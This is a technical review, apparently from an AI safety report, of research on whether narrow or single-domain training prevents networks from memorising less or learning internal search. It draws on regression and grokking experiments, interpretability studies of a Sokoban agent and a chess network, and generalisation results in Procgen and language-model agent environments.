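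Leaving a gap in the training tasks limits generalisation less dependably than keeping all the tasks in one small region. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) measures diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces, or sets of directions, in which the tasks lie. It proves for a simplified setting that diverse training can produce good performance in regions that no training task could have come from, and finds the same in a GPT-2-style transformer. But Goddard and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers failed on tasks at right angles to all those in training. The directions the training data cover may therefore matter more than whether the data include a particular task.

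### Fit against complexity

Above the threshold, a network ends up with the general solution even though the memorised one would earn a better training score. Raventós and colleagues took this as evidence that Bayesian inference over the training tasks (weighing each task by its prior probability and its fit to the evidence) cannot fully explain in-context learning. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this conclusion in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, arguing that a Bayesian account works if it also covers the choice between the two solutions.

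Wurgaft and colleagues argue that which solution a network learns depends on a trade-off between how well the solution fits the data and how complex it is. The memorised solution fits better but becomes more complex with every task, while the general solution stays equally complex however many tasks there are. They tested this on transformers trained on regression, a classification problem and estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn. Their model, which has three adjustable parameters, predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training without using the networks' weights.

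The account also explains why the length of training matters. The memorised solution fits the data better, and this advantage grows as the data accumulate, while the penalty for storing a given set of tasks stays the same. With an intermediate number of tasks, a transformer therefore behaves like the general solution at first and later switches to memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time before this switch grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. Longer training favours stored tasks here, whereas in the 2019 toy model it favoured search.

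*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (October 2026) derives the same sequence for documents that mix a limited number of topics. Above a threshold number of topics, the network learns a general solution first and later replaces it with a specialised one. The general solution lasts longer the more topics there are, and the amount of text needed to specialise is proportional to the number of topics times the vocabulary size. More topics therefore delay specialisation, but enough text on the same topics can still cause it.

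A threshold measured in one training run may not be permanent. Raventós and colleagues trained their small transformers four times longer, for two million steps, and the threshold did not move. With few tasks, the networks came closest to ridge regression partway through training and then shifted towards the memorised solution. Quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubled the number of steps before this shift. Above 1,024 tasks no shift appeared, which Raventós and colleagues interpreted as a real difference in how the networks learn. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, the shift may still happen, but after more than two million steps.

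### Enough examples of a single task

Even with one task, a network can change from memorising to a general method if it has enough examples. Researchers have studied this mainly through grokking, in which a network first fits its training examples and only much later becomes accurate on others. The usual test is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. A clock with 97 hours gives 9,409 addition problems. The network trains on some of these and is tested on the rest.

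*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes two competing circuits, or groups of connections, inside the network, one that stores answers and one that calculates them. Training with weight decay penalises large parameters, so it favours the circuit that gives confident answers with smaller ones. Storing more examples takes larger parameters, while calculating takes parameters of about the same size however many examples there are. The two circuits are equally efficient at some critical dataset size, and below it memorising is more efficient.

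*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports that a simplified transformer trained on modular addition memorised its examples and never generalised when it had too little data. At the critical size, the smallest amount of data that let it generalise, it slowly reached perfect accuracy on new sums. With more data, the number of steps this took fell from 3,500 to 500. The study also looked for critical sizes in classifying film and business reviews, where no short exact rule gives the answer.

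But efficiency under weight decay can't be the whole explanation. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) trained a small network without weight decay on 80% of the possible sums, and it still reached perfect accuracy on the rest. They attribute this generalisation to symmetries in the data. For instance, a training set that contains both 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 shows that order makes no difference. Turning off weight decay is therefore not enough to keep a network memorising, and the choice of examples may matter as well as their number.

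A general method for addition is still domain-specific, so critical data size is relevant only to whether a network trained on one narrow task memorises a table of answers or learns a procedure for that task.

### What a developer could control

The most direct advice from these experiments is to train on few tasks and keep them close together. Applying it requires counting tasks and measuring the distance between them, which is easy for lists of numbers but much harder for ordinary data. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks, and Goddard and colleagues make a similar point about measuring how similar tasks are outside linear problems. A developer would have to find the threshold by experiment for each model and kind of data.

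Model size has no consistent effect, so neither a small model nor a large one is a safe choice in general. In the regression experiment, the larger transformer's threshold was about eight times the smaller one's, so it could memorise more tasks before learning a general method, although widening it further made no difference. But Kirsch and colleagues found general learning only in transformers that were large enough. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that larger networks need less data to generalise in modular addition. Depth had no effect on the 120° threshold.

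Limiting working memory looks more promising. Kirsch and colleagues compared several types of network and found that how much information a network could carry forward from earlier examples predicted general learning better than its number of parameters did. A simple network that saw only one image at a time did not generalize to new tasks at any size they tried. Withholding solved examples removes what in-context learning depends on, but also a convenient way to instruct a model.

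Architecture can affect how well a network handles new tasks, even when the training tasks stay the same. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two one-layer networks trained on the same 24 tasks. One expanded its inputs into a large fixed set of features, while the other learned a nonlinear adjustment to its output. With plenty of data, the first had a slightly lower error on the training tasks (0.037 against 0.046) but a much higher error on new tasks (0.657 against 0.354). Always answering zero would give an error of 1. Training on more tasks removes the first network's advantage on the training tasks, but this crossover only compares the two architectures and does not show when either adopts a general method.

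Training time also matters, because a network stopped early may still be in the general phase that precedes memorising, or may not yet have learned a general method that would appear with more training. A transformer that Kirsch and colleagues trained on scrambled pictures of clothing made almost no progress for about 35,000 steps and then improved abruptly. Repeated tests on held-out tasks would reveal either change. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) suggests tracking the gap between the error on new tasks and the training error, divided by the training error. In its experiments, a value of about five roughly separates memorising from generalising.

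None of these thresholds marks the point at which a network learns to search. Ridge regression is a general method, but it calculates its answer directly, without comparing alternatives. The memorised predictor is closer to search because it scores every stored task against the examples, but a network could produce the same outputs in a different way. A network could therefore cross a diversity threshold without learning to search, or stay below one while choosing among stored options. The lever problem comes closest to planning, because an early pull can lead to better results later, but it only requires trying the uncertain lever a few times and then keeping to the better one.

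## Does training on a single domain keep search from forming?

Training on a single domain does not reliably keep search from forming. The clearest counterexample is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Researchers have found plans inside it and changed its behaviour by editing them. A chess network also looks ahead, though it is less clear that it compares alternatives. Some other networks trained on one domain seem to rely on heuristics, but search would have helped little with their tasks.

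### A Sokoban agent with no built-in planner

Sokoban is hard to play by rules of thumb because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can leave a box stuck in a corner and make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network at DeepMind on levels with four boxes and a 10-by-10 board. It learned by trial and error, from rewards for getting boxes onto targets and completing levels. The researchers did not give it a planning procedure or a model of how moves change the board.

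The design did give the network time to compute, since its three layers run three times before every move. Each layer also keeps a memory laid out like the board. After a billion steps of play, the agent solved 99% of test levels it had never seen. Agents with some built-in structure for planning solved between 56% and 84%.

Guez and colleagues then made the trained agent wait for up to ten turns before its first move. Although the board did not change during the wait, the agent solved about 5% more of a set of harder levels. Extra time would help a procedure that is still working out a route, but not a lookup table. The agent had trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

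These results suggest planning, but they are all about behaviour. Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by what an agent can do and didn't look for plans inside the network.

### Training on fewer levels

Their study also directly tested narrowing within a domain. They trained networks on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 distinct levels and compared success on the training levels with success on new ones. They used both the network described above and a smaller version with one layer, run once per move. The smaller version had only about 14% fewer parameters but did about a third of the computation.

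With 10,000 levels, the larger network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, while the smaller network's was 33.5 points lower. Even with 90 times fewer levels, the larger network therefore learned a method that mostly worked on levels it hadn't seen. The results were very similar in Boxworld, a game about collecting keys and opening locked boxes in the right order.

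The larger network might have been able to memorise 10,000 levels. Each level has a fixed starting layout and an attempt lasts at most 120 moves, so storing one route per level would take at most 1.2 million moves. The network has about two million parameters. The comparison is rough, because a parameter does not store exactly one move, but it suggests that something other than lack of space stopped the network from memorising. For 900,000 levels, the stored routes could total 108 million moves.

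The networks trained on 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels, which Guez and colleagues attribute to a lack of practice material. An agent that learns by trial and error has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from success, and a large set of levels contains easy ones that prepare it for the harder ones. Narrowing the training this far produced a weaker agent that had not reliably memorised its levels.

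The gap between the two sizes of network fits the 2019 toy model, in which a limit on run-time computation favours stored responses. It doesn't prove that the larger network searched and the smaller one memorised, since good heuristics would also work on new levels. Researchers would have to look inside networks trained on different numbers of levels to find out whether plans disappear as the number falls.

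### Finding and editing the plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside an agent of the same design trained on the full set of 900,000 levels. They guessed that it would plan square by square. For each square, they wanted to know which direction the player would next step onto it from, and which direction a box would next leave it in. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never.

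They trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict these answers from the part of the network's memory that corresponds to the square. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the agent's memory contained information about its own future moves in a form that the board did not provide.

Together, the predictions for all the squares form routes from boxes to targets. As the network ran, Bush and colleagues saw several routes grow at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one example, the agent began with an obvious route for a box, then formed a longer one when the first turned out to be unworkable. When the agent had to wait five turns before moving, its plans became more accurate predictions of its actions. The agent began to form plans at about the same point in training as it began to benefit from waiting.

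A network might contain such information without using it, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player to reach the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box to reach its target. The agent normally chose the short route. They then added the pattern for "never" to the agent's memory along the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one.

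| What the edit redirected | Success when editing layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random patterns of similar strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's path | 95% | 90% | 99% | 28–34% |
| A box's route | 56% | 73% | 81% | 4–32% |

An edit counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level and took the long route. The agent's plans must therefore influence its actions over many moves.

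Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such an agent forms its plans. The network's memory consists of many channels, each a grid with one value per square. Some channels represent pushes in a particular direction, so a high value on a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right. Learned weights then extend each route one square at a time, and other, weaker weights let the route turn.

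When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another route develop. When two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the erasing to backtracking, in which a search program abandons a dead end and returns to an earlier choice. They also found that the weights encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game's rules.

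The researchers tested whether the 59 channels that held routes mattered by repeatedly wiping their stored values. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, while wiping the same number of route channels, chosen at random, reduced it by 41.3%. The researchers found the same kind of mechanism in four other networks they had trained from different random starting points.

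This agent constructs possible routes and selects among them, so it learned to search even though it was trained on a single game with simple rules. Training on a single domain therefore did not achieve the stronger aim of preventing learned search altogether.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In the 2019 discussion of heuristics, one of the co-authors suspected that AlphaZero's network did some search of its own, but had no way to check. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) have since examined a similar network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. It comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that combines the network with a hand-written search procedure. The researchers removed that procedure and studied the network alone. The network takes one position as input and, in a single pass, outputs a probability for each legal move. Even so, it has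 a rating of over 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not, assuming that these were the hardest to solve by heuristics. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies and the player moves again. The researchers wanted to know whether the network used the third of these moves when it chose the first.

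The network has a separate set of activations, or internal values, for each square of the board. Researchers replaced the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position. In one of the later layers, doing this to the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move by an average equivalent to a fall in its probability from 50% to 13%. Among the squares with no obvious connection to the solution, even the most influential had an effect equivalent to a fall to only about 37%.

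They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, cut the odds of the correct move by a factor of at least 4.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, while the same kind of probe reached 15% on an untrained copy.

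Search involves comparing several lines of play, not just looking ahead along one, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network does this. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested it on 609 positions in which two lines were about equally good. Interfering with the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if it was comparing them. Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and faint traces of the seventh. The network treated different types of position quite differently, for instance when checkmate was near, and Cruz could not determine whether it was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

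Leela is a less pure example than the Sokoban agent because its training data, though limited to a single game, came from a planner. Its network learned to reproduce the preferences of a hand-written search procedure that had examined many continuations of each position. A developer who wants to avoid learned search may therefore need to check where the training examples come from as well as how varied they are, although the Sokoban agent learned to plan without examples from a planner.

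Heuristics can also override Leela's look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. About 87% of these involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. Yet in 97% of cases, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

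The look-ahead mechanism was working normally in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues traced the errors to a preference in the network's last layers for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. When they adjusted the activations to weaken this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjustment let the network solve 519 that it had previously failed, but it also made the network fail 129 that it had previously solved.

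In these puzzles, the network found a checkmate two moves away and then discarded it. An observer who saw only its moves might conclude that it played cautiously and couldn't find the checkmate. Poor play in difficult positions is therefore weak evidence that narrow training has kept a network from learning to look ahead.

### Puzzle networks that revise their answers

In 2025, researchers introduced small networks that solve puzzles by repeatedly revising their answers. The best known is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters and can revise its answer up to 16 times. Its developers trained versions of it on Sudoku, mazes and ARC, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. The repeated revision could be a kind of search or a series of guesses.

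When HRM solves a difficult Sudoku of the kind it trained on, it keeps the solution. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) tested it on much easier puzzles, with only one row or even one number missing. HRM often found the answer and then changed it to a wrong one, and it kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. Occasionally it never found the one missing number.

A program that solves Sudoku by trying numbers and checking them against the rules would immediately solve a puzzle with one empty cell. HRM solves hard puzzles but doesn't reliably solve nearly finished ones, which were missing from its training. So it hasn't learned a reliable general procedure for Sudoku, though it may still use some search on the hard puzzles.

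How these networks use their repeated passes also depends on the puzzle. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) compares HRM with a related network, TRM, by tracking an internal score through successive passes. In mazes, the score changed early. In Sudoku, the networks refined their answers over more passes, and in ARC there was no single sharp change. A developer could not infer from a network's behaviour on mazes how a network of the same design would approach Sudoku.

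The length of training matters too, because a network can get worse at solving new puzzles as training continues. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) includes results for two simpler networks of about the same size, which also make repeated passes. They did best after four rounds of training, when they solved 51.4% and 48.4% of 500 new Sudokus, but after six rounds they solved only 25.4% and 9.6%. They may have begun to memorise their training puzzles, or their training may have become unstable. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

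### Heuristics for Othello and for orbits

Other single-domain networks offer more support for narrow training. One of the most studied is a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the list of moves so far. Jenner and colleagues note that other researchers had shown that such networks keep track of the board, even though they are never shown it. Researchers who examined the network more closely in 2024 described a bundle of heuristics, with many separate rules for particular squares and patterns of moves, rather than one compact rule for updating the board after each move.

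Vafa and colleagues (2025) found something similar in physics. They trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did accurately. But when they adapted the network to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newtonian mechanics. It seemed to have learned heuristics that worked for orbits and little else, rather than Newton's law of gravitation, which explains all the paths.

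These results show that a network can do very well in one domain without a compact, general account of how the domain works. They are weaker evidence about whether it will learn to search, because neither network had to choose actions to reach a goal. The Othello network only had to predict legal moves, which requires knowing the board but not looking ahead, and its training did not reward winning. The other network predicted a planet's next position, which involves no choice.

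In Sokoban and chess, the value of a move depends on what happens many moves later. Similarly, Richens and colleagues found that competence at distant goals requires a world model, while competence at one-step goals may not. A developer limited to one domain may therefore have more influence over whether search forms by choosing the model's task within that domain. Search is less useful for predicting a molecule's properties than for planning a sequence of reactions to make it, though both tasks belong to chemistry.

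### One domain, many instances

The 2019 toy model counts instances that need different responses, and a single domain can contain any number of them. In chess, for example, a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 810,000 possible sequences of four moves.

Training exposes chess networks to a good deal of this variety. ChessBench, a large public dataset, contains about 528 million positions from 10 million games. A set of 900,000 Sokoban levels is less varied, but still far more varied than what most people would call a narrow set of tasks.

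Limiting the domain therefore does not limit task diversity, and a developer has to restrict the instances separately. How easy this is depends on the domain. Sokoban has no opponent and no element of chance, so if a developer trained an agent on one level, always from the same starting layout, a single list of moves could solve the task. Fixing the starting position does very little in chess, where every game already starts from the same position and different replies by the opponent lead to different games.

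Thresholds measured in simple regression problems suggest that a network memorises when it trains on fewer than some number of instances. The Sokoban experiments do not establish a comparable threshold for search. The larger agent did well on new levels after training on 10,000 levels, while agents trained on 1,000 had trouble learning at all. If there is a range in which an agent plays its training levels well by memory alone, the three training-set sizes tested did not locate it.

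### Can the search take a new goal?

Narrow training could still achieve the weaker aim of keeping any search within the domain. The Sokoban agent's search is retargetable to a degree, because it can plan for whatever arrangement of walls, boxes and targets it is given. Bush and colleagues found that it adjusted its plans even when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, which never happened in training. Taufeeque and colleagues got an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level by making the weights that extend its routes 1.4 times as strong.

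All of these are new versions of the same goal. The agent's plans consist of pushes and steps in four directions, and the weights that extend those plans encode how boxes move. It has no input for telling it to keep the boxes off the targets or do anything outside the game. The researchers who edited its plans could make it push a box along a different route, but they did not give it a different goal.

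Chess variants are a harder test because they keep the pieces and most of the rules but change the situation. In Chess960, each player's back-row pieces start in a random order, which makes memorised openings useless. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a transformer with 9 million parameters that had a rating of 2054 in ordinary fast games on Lichess but only 1539 in Chess960.

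Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a larger network (about 270 million parameters) to imitate Stockfish, a leading chess program. They used ChessBench data but removed positions that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece. Then they gave the network unfamiliar positions and compared its moves with Stockfish's.

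| Position | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with combinations of pieces absent from training | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The low rate of matching Stockfish's first choice in Chess960 is partly due to the scoring, because a starting position usually has several good moves. The last row shows a clearer failure. On a board unlike any in its training, the network rarely found a good move, though it could still make legal ones.

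Mészáros and colleagues also tried Horde, a variant that changes one side's goal. White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing every white piece instead of by checkmate. Across the variants, the network showed some basic adaptation of strategy but was weaker than programs that search explicitly. The comparison needs care because the standard version of Stockfish can't play Horde. Its programmers built it around checkmate, so the experiment required a special version that supports variants. This shows that even powerful search written by hand doesn't automatically work with new goals.

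The tests on variants also don't show how well learned search transfers, since nobody established that the tested networks search. Jenner and colleagues thought that a network similar to Leela's in design and strength might have learned to look ahead. If the tested networks rely mainly on heuristics, their poor results in unfamiliar positions reflect the limits of heuristics. Cruz suggested testing Leela's look-ahead on chess with slightly different rules, which would address the question more directly.

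So far, the search that researchers have found inside single-domain networks has stayed within its domain. This gives some support to the weaker aim, but the games made that aim easy to achieve. Each game has one fixed kind of goal and a short list of possible actions, so the network never had to handle a new kind of goal. Many useful domains have more varied goals. A system trained only to plan shipments might have to minimise cost for one customer, meet a deadline for another and avoid a closed port for a third. Even in this narrow domain, good performance would favour a search procedure that accepts many different goals.

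## How much capability does narrow training give up?

Narrow training can make a model less useful in three ways. The model may never learn the intended skill, it may learn the skill only for the cases in its training data, or it may learn the skill well without improving at other tasks. The first leaves the model useless, however safe it is. The second is also a serious loss, because most useful work consists of new cases. A developer who wants a domain-restricted system will accept the third, and may even prefer it.

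### When a skill depends on easier ones

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) designed a task that a network can learn from fairly broad data but apparently not from narrow data. The network receives a string of zeros and ones, a few of which are control bits and the rest task bits. Each control bit has its own group of task bits, and the network has to predict whether the groups whose control bits are on contain an odd or even number of ones in total. It has to learn from examples which task bits belong to which control bit.

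For example, suppose there are two control bits, A and B, and six task bits with values 1 0 1 1 0 1. A's group is the first and fourth task bits, and B's group is the second and sixth.

| Control bits switched on | Task bits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 2 | Even |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | Odd |
| A and B | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | Odd |

Michaud and his co-authors call a task atomic if one control bit is switched on, and composite if several are. A network that can do two atomic tasks has little left to learn to do the composite of them, since knowing whether two numbers are even or odd is enough to know whether their sum is. For example, an even number plus an odd number is always odd.

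Learning the composite task directly is much harder, because a partly correct solution is no more accurate than guessing. Even if a network has found three of the four relevant bits, the fourth is as likely to be a one as a zero. Gradient descent relies on small improvements, so this is a clear case of what Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of reachability. The real experiment had 64 task bits and four control bits, with four task bits in each group. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion to choose the 16 that the composite task depends on.

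Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four atomic tasks and the composite one. Within 2 billion samples, 27 networks learned the composite task, typically in fewer than 200 million. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, none learned it within 2 billion samples, even though every sample was an example of that task, compared with one in five in the mixture.

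These networks had two hidden layers. With only one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite task from the mixture, and they took much longer. A plausible explanation is that the first layer computes the answers to the atomic tasks and the second combines them. But the mixture also helped the networks with one hidden layer, so the atomic tasks must be useful in some other way too.

Michaud and colleagues describe their task as "fairly contrived" and don't know whether the effects are as strong on real tasks. They also point out that in many domains developers can train a specialised model on data from that domain alone. A self-driving car, for instance, doesn't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

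Even if the effect is common, it isn't a reason to train on everything. The broader data consisted of four simpler versions of the same puzzle, which a developer could include without leaving the domain. But easy tasks may also help a network learn to search, which is the risk in adding them. Part of a search algorithm may be useless on a hard task, just as knowing three of the four relevant bits is useless in the parity puzzle, and easier tasks may help a network learn the whole in both cases. The parity experiment can't show whether this happens with search, because its networks had no options to choose among.

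The difficulty of training problems matters for language models too. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to sort lists using reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). When all the lists were short, the model soon mastered them and stopped improving. When the lists ranged from short to very long, it learned slowly because too few were at a useful level of difficulty. It did best when a program raised the difficulty each time the model got at least 90% of the hardest current problems right. The model needed problems of varied difficulty, but all of them were sorting problems.

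### New levels of the same game

A model that has learned its training cases may still fail on slightly different ones. Computer games are convenient for measuring this because a program can generate any number of levels and researchers can keep some for testing. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) used CoinRun, a game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained each agent for 256 million steps, on either a fixed set of between 100 and 16,000 levels or an unlimited supply, and compared a small network with a deeper one.

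| Training levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels | Small network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 66.8% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 72.5% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% | 75.6% |
| 8,000 | 98.1% | 97.3% | 84.0% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 87.6% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | 90.0% |

After training on 100 levels, the deeper network almost always succeeded on those levels but failed on a third of new ones. The difference became small only after it trained on several thousand levels. The small network still had trouble with new levels after training on 16,000.

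Mazes required more variety. An agent trained on 1,000 random mazes solved 92% of those mazes but only 68% of new ones, and it took 64,000 training mazes to raise the figure for new ones to about 98%. In these agents, the preference for short solutions wasn't strong enough to produce a reliable general method from 1,000 mazes, despite the argument that it could produce a general maze-solver from even a single long maze.

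Narrow training can also reduce performance on the training levels. In a harder version of CoinRun with coins scattered over many platforms, an agent trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. An agent trained on 1,600 levels scored 10.4 on its training levels, and one trained on an unlimited supply scored 16.0. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set acts as a curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others. Guez and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why their Sokoban agents did badly with only 1,000 levels.

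Random events during training can undo some of the narrowing. In CoinRun, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones improved its play on new levels more than several standard methods of preventing overfitting did. The random actions presumably kept taking the agent to places off any memorised route. A developer who wants a memorised policy would have to limit this randomness as well as the number of levels.

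In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the method to Procgen, a set of 16 games. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap in performance between training levels and new ones. Larger networks again did better on new levels.

The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. Each agent started on the first level, moved to the next when it succeeded and started again when it failed. In most games, the agents became good at the first several levels. But when the researchers put the levels in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general. They had learned a routine for one sequence of levels and were of little use on any other. Such a routine is close to what the strictest form of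 narrow training aims for, and the result shows how much capability that training can give up.

### How to read a failure on new levels

An agent can score poorly on new levels even when it has the ability to play them. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on 200 levels from each of eight Procgen games and compared their scores with random play. The networks assign a probability to every action, so a tester can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most probable action. This choice greatly affected the scores in some games.

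In a digging game called miner, random play scored 1.17 on new levels. The trained agents scored 5.93 when Keshari sampled actions from the probabilities they assigned, but only 0.60 when he always took the most probable action. In the game fruitbot, always taking the most probable action scored higher, at 25.79 against 22.89. A tester who used only one of these methods for choosing actions could therefore conclude that narrow training had removed an ability that the agent still had.

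The usual practice does not guard against this. Keshari examined the published code of twelve earlier Procgen projects, eleven of which tested agents on new levels. All eleven sampled actions according to their probabilities, but nine never explicitly chose to.

In another game, heist, the agents did no better than random play on new levels. More training raised their score on familiar levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but made no difference on new ones. A memorised policy would produce this pattern, although scores alone can't show what the networks had learned.

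A change in task difficulty can be fairly easy for language models to handle. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the easier tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Its score on the harder tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5 out of 100. Training on the harder tasks raised it to 81.4, only about four points higher. However, the model had already been through broad pretraining, so this is weak evidence about models trained narrowly from the start.

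### Gains that stay in one place

Xi and colleagues also trained the model in each of five environments separately and then tested it in the other four. The scores are out of 100.

| Training environment | Score there before training | Score there after training | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 28.6 | 86.5 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | 31.2 | 46.1 | +5.9 |
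| TextCraft (crafting objects in a game) | 33.6 | 80.9 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 26.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 67.0 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model improved mostly in the environment it was trained in, but the effect on other environments varied widely. Training in BabyAI reduced the model's WebShop score from 28.6 to about 10, while training in SearchQA raised it to 47. Xi and colleagues link these differences to the background knowledge each environment requires and to what the agent can observe and do. When they trained the model on a mixture of environments, it did consistently well overall.

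More practice on the same kind of problem does not appear to make up for a lack of variety. Zeng and colleagues built 400 environments, each of which generates unlimited problems of one kind, such as sorting lists, solving Sudoku or finding a route through a network. They trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of these environments, keeping all other conditions the same, and tested them on 50 environments kept out of training. Every model did better on the unfamiliar problems as the number of training environments grew. Models trained on a single environment still had unlimited examples, so they were short of variety rather than practice.

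*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares training on 20,000 programming problems of one type with training on 20,000 spread over four types. The more varied set led to better results on mathematics tests, which were outside the training domain. On programming tests, training on the varied set worked about as well as training on 25,000 real competition problems, and better when the model had ten attempts.

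*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between collecting more attempts at a fixed benchmark, adding tasks that follow the same rules, and building new worlds with different rules. It argues that language-model agents often fail badly when the rules change, and that more data from a single benchmark would not solve this. This is fairly good news for developers of domain-restricted systems, because adding tasks under fixed rules may improve a system within its domain without preparing it for others. Adding ever more varied environments brings diminishing benefits, according to the survey *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025).

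But transfer doesn't depend only on the number of environments. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that language-model agents trained on Sokoban still performed strongly in much more realistic settings, including a simulated science laboratory. Training seemed to preserve wider abilities better when the environment contained a lot of information and required complex planning. The study covers few domains and presents this only as an indication. Still, it complicates the case for narrow training, because a pretrained model that practises even a single abstract puzzle may lose little of its ability to act elsewhere if the puzzle demands planning.

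### When variety gets in the way

Training on varied tasks can also make it harder for a model to keep learning. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, using Banyan, a grid world where an agent has to make a particular object by combining or transforming others in the right order. The agent can see the grid and is told which object to make, but it has to learn the recipe. Banyan let the researchers separately vary the layout of the walls, the objects in a recipe and the structure of the recipe.

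Agents first trained on one set of tasks and then switched to another. When the first set was more varied in any of these respects, their success rate fell less at the switch. The same happened in a game where a moving point pushes objects around. The success rate fell by about 95 percentage points when the recipes changed for an agent that had practised only one recipe, and by about 50 for an agent that had practised 1,000. After learning the new recipes, the one-recipe agent had also become about 80 points worse at its original task, while the 1,000-recipe agent had forgotten almost nothing.

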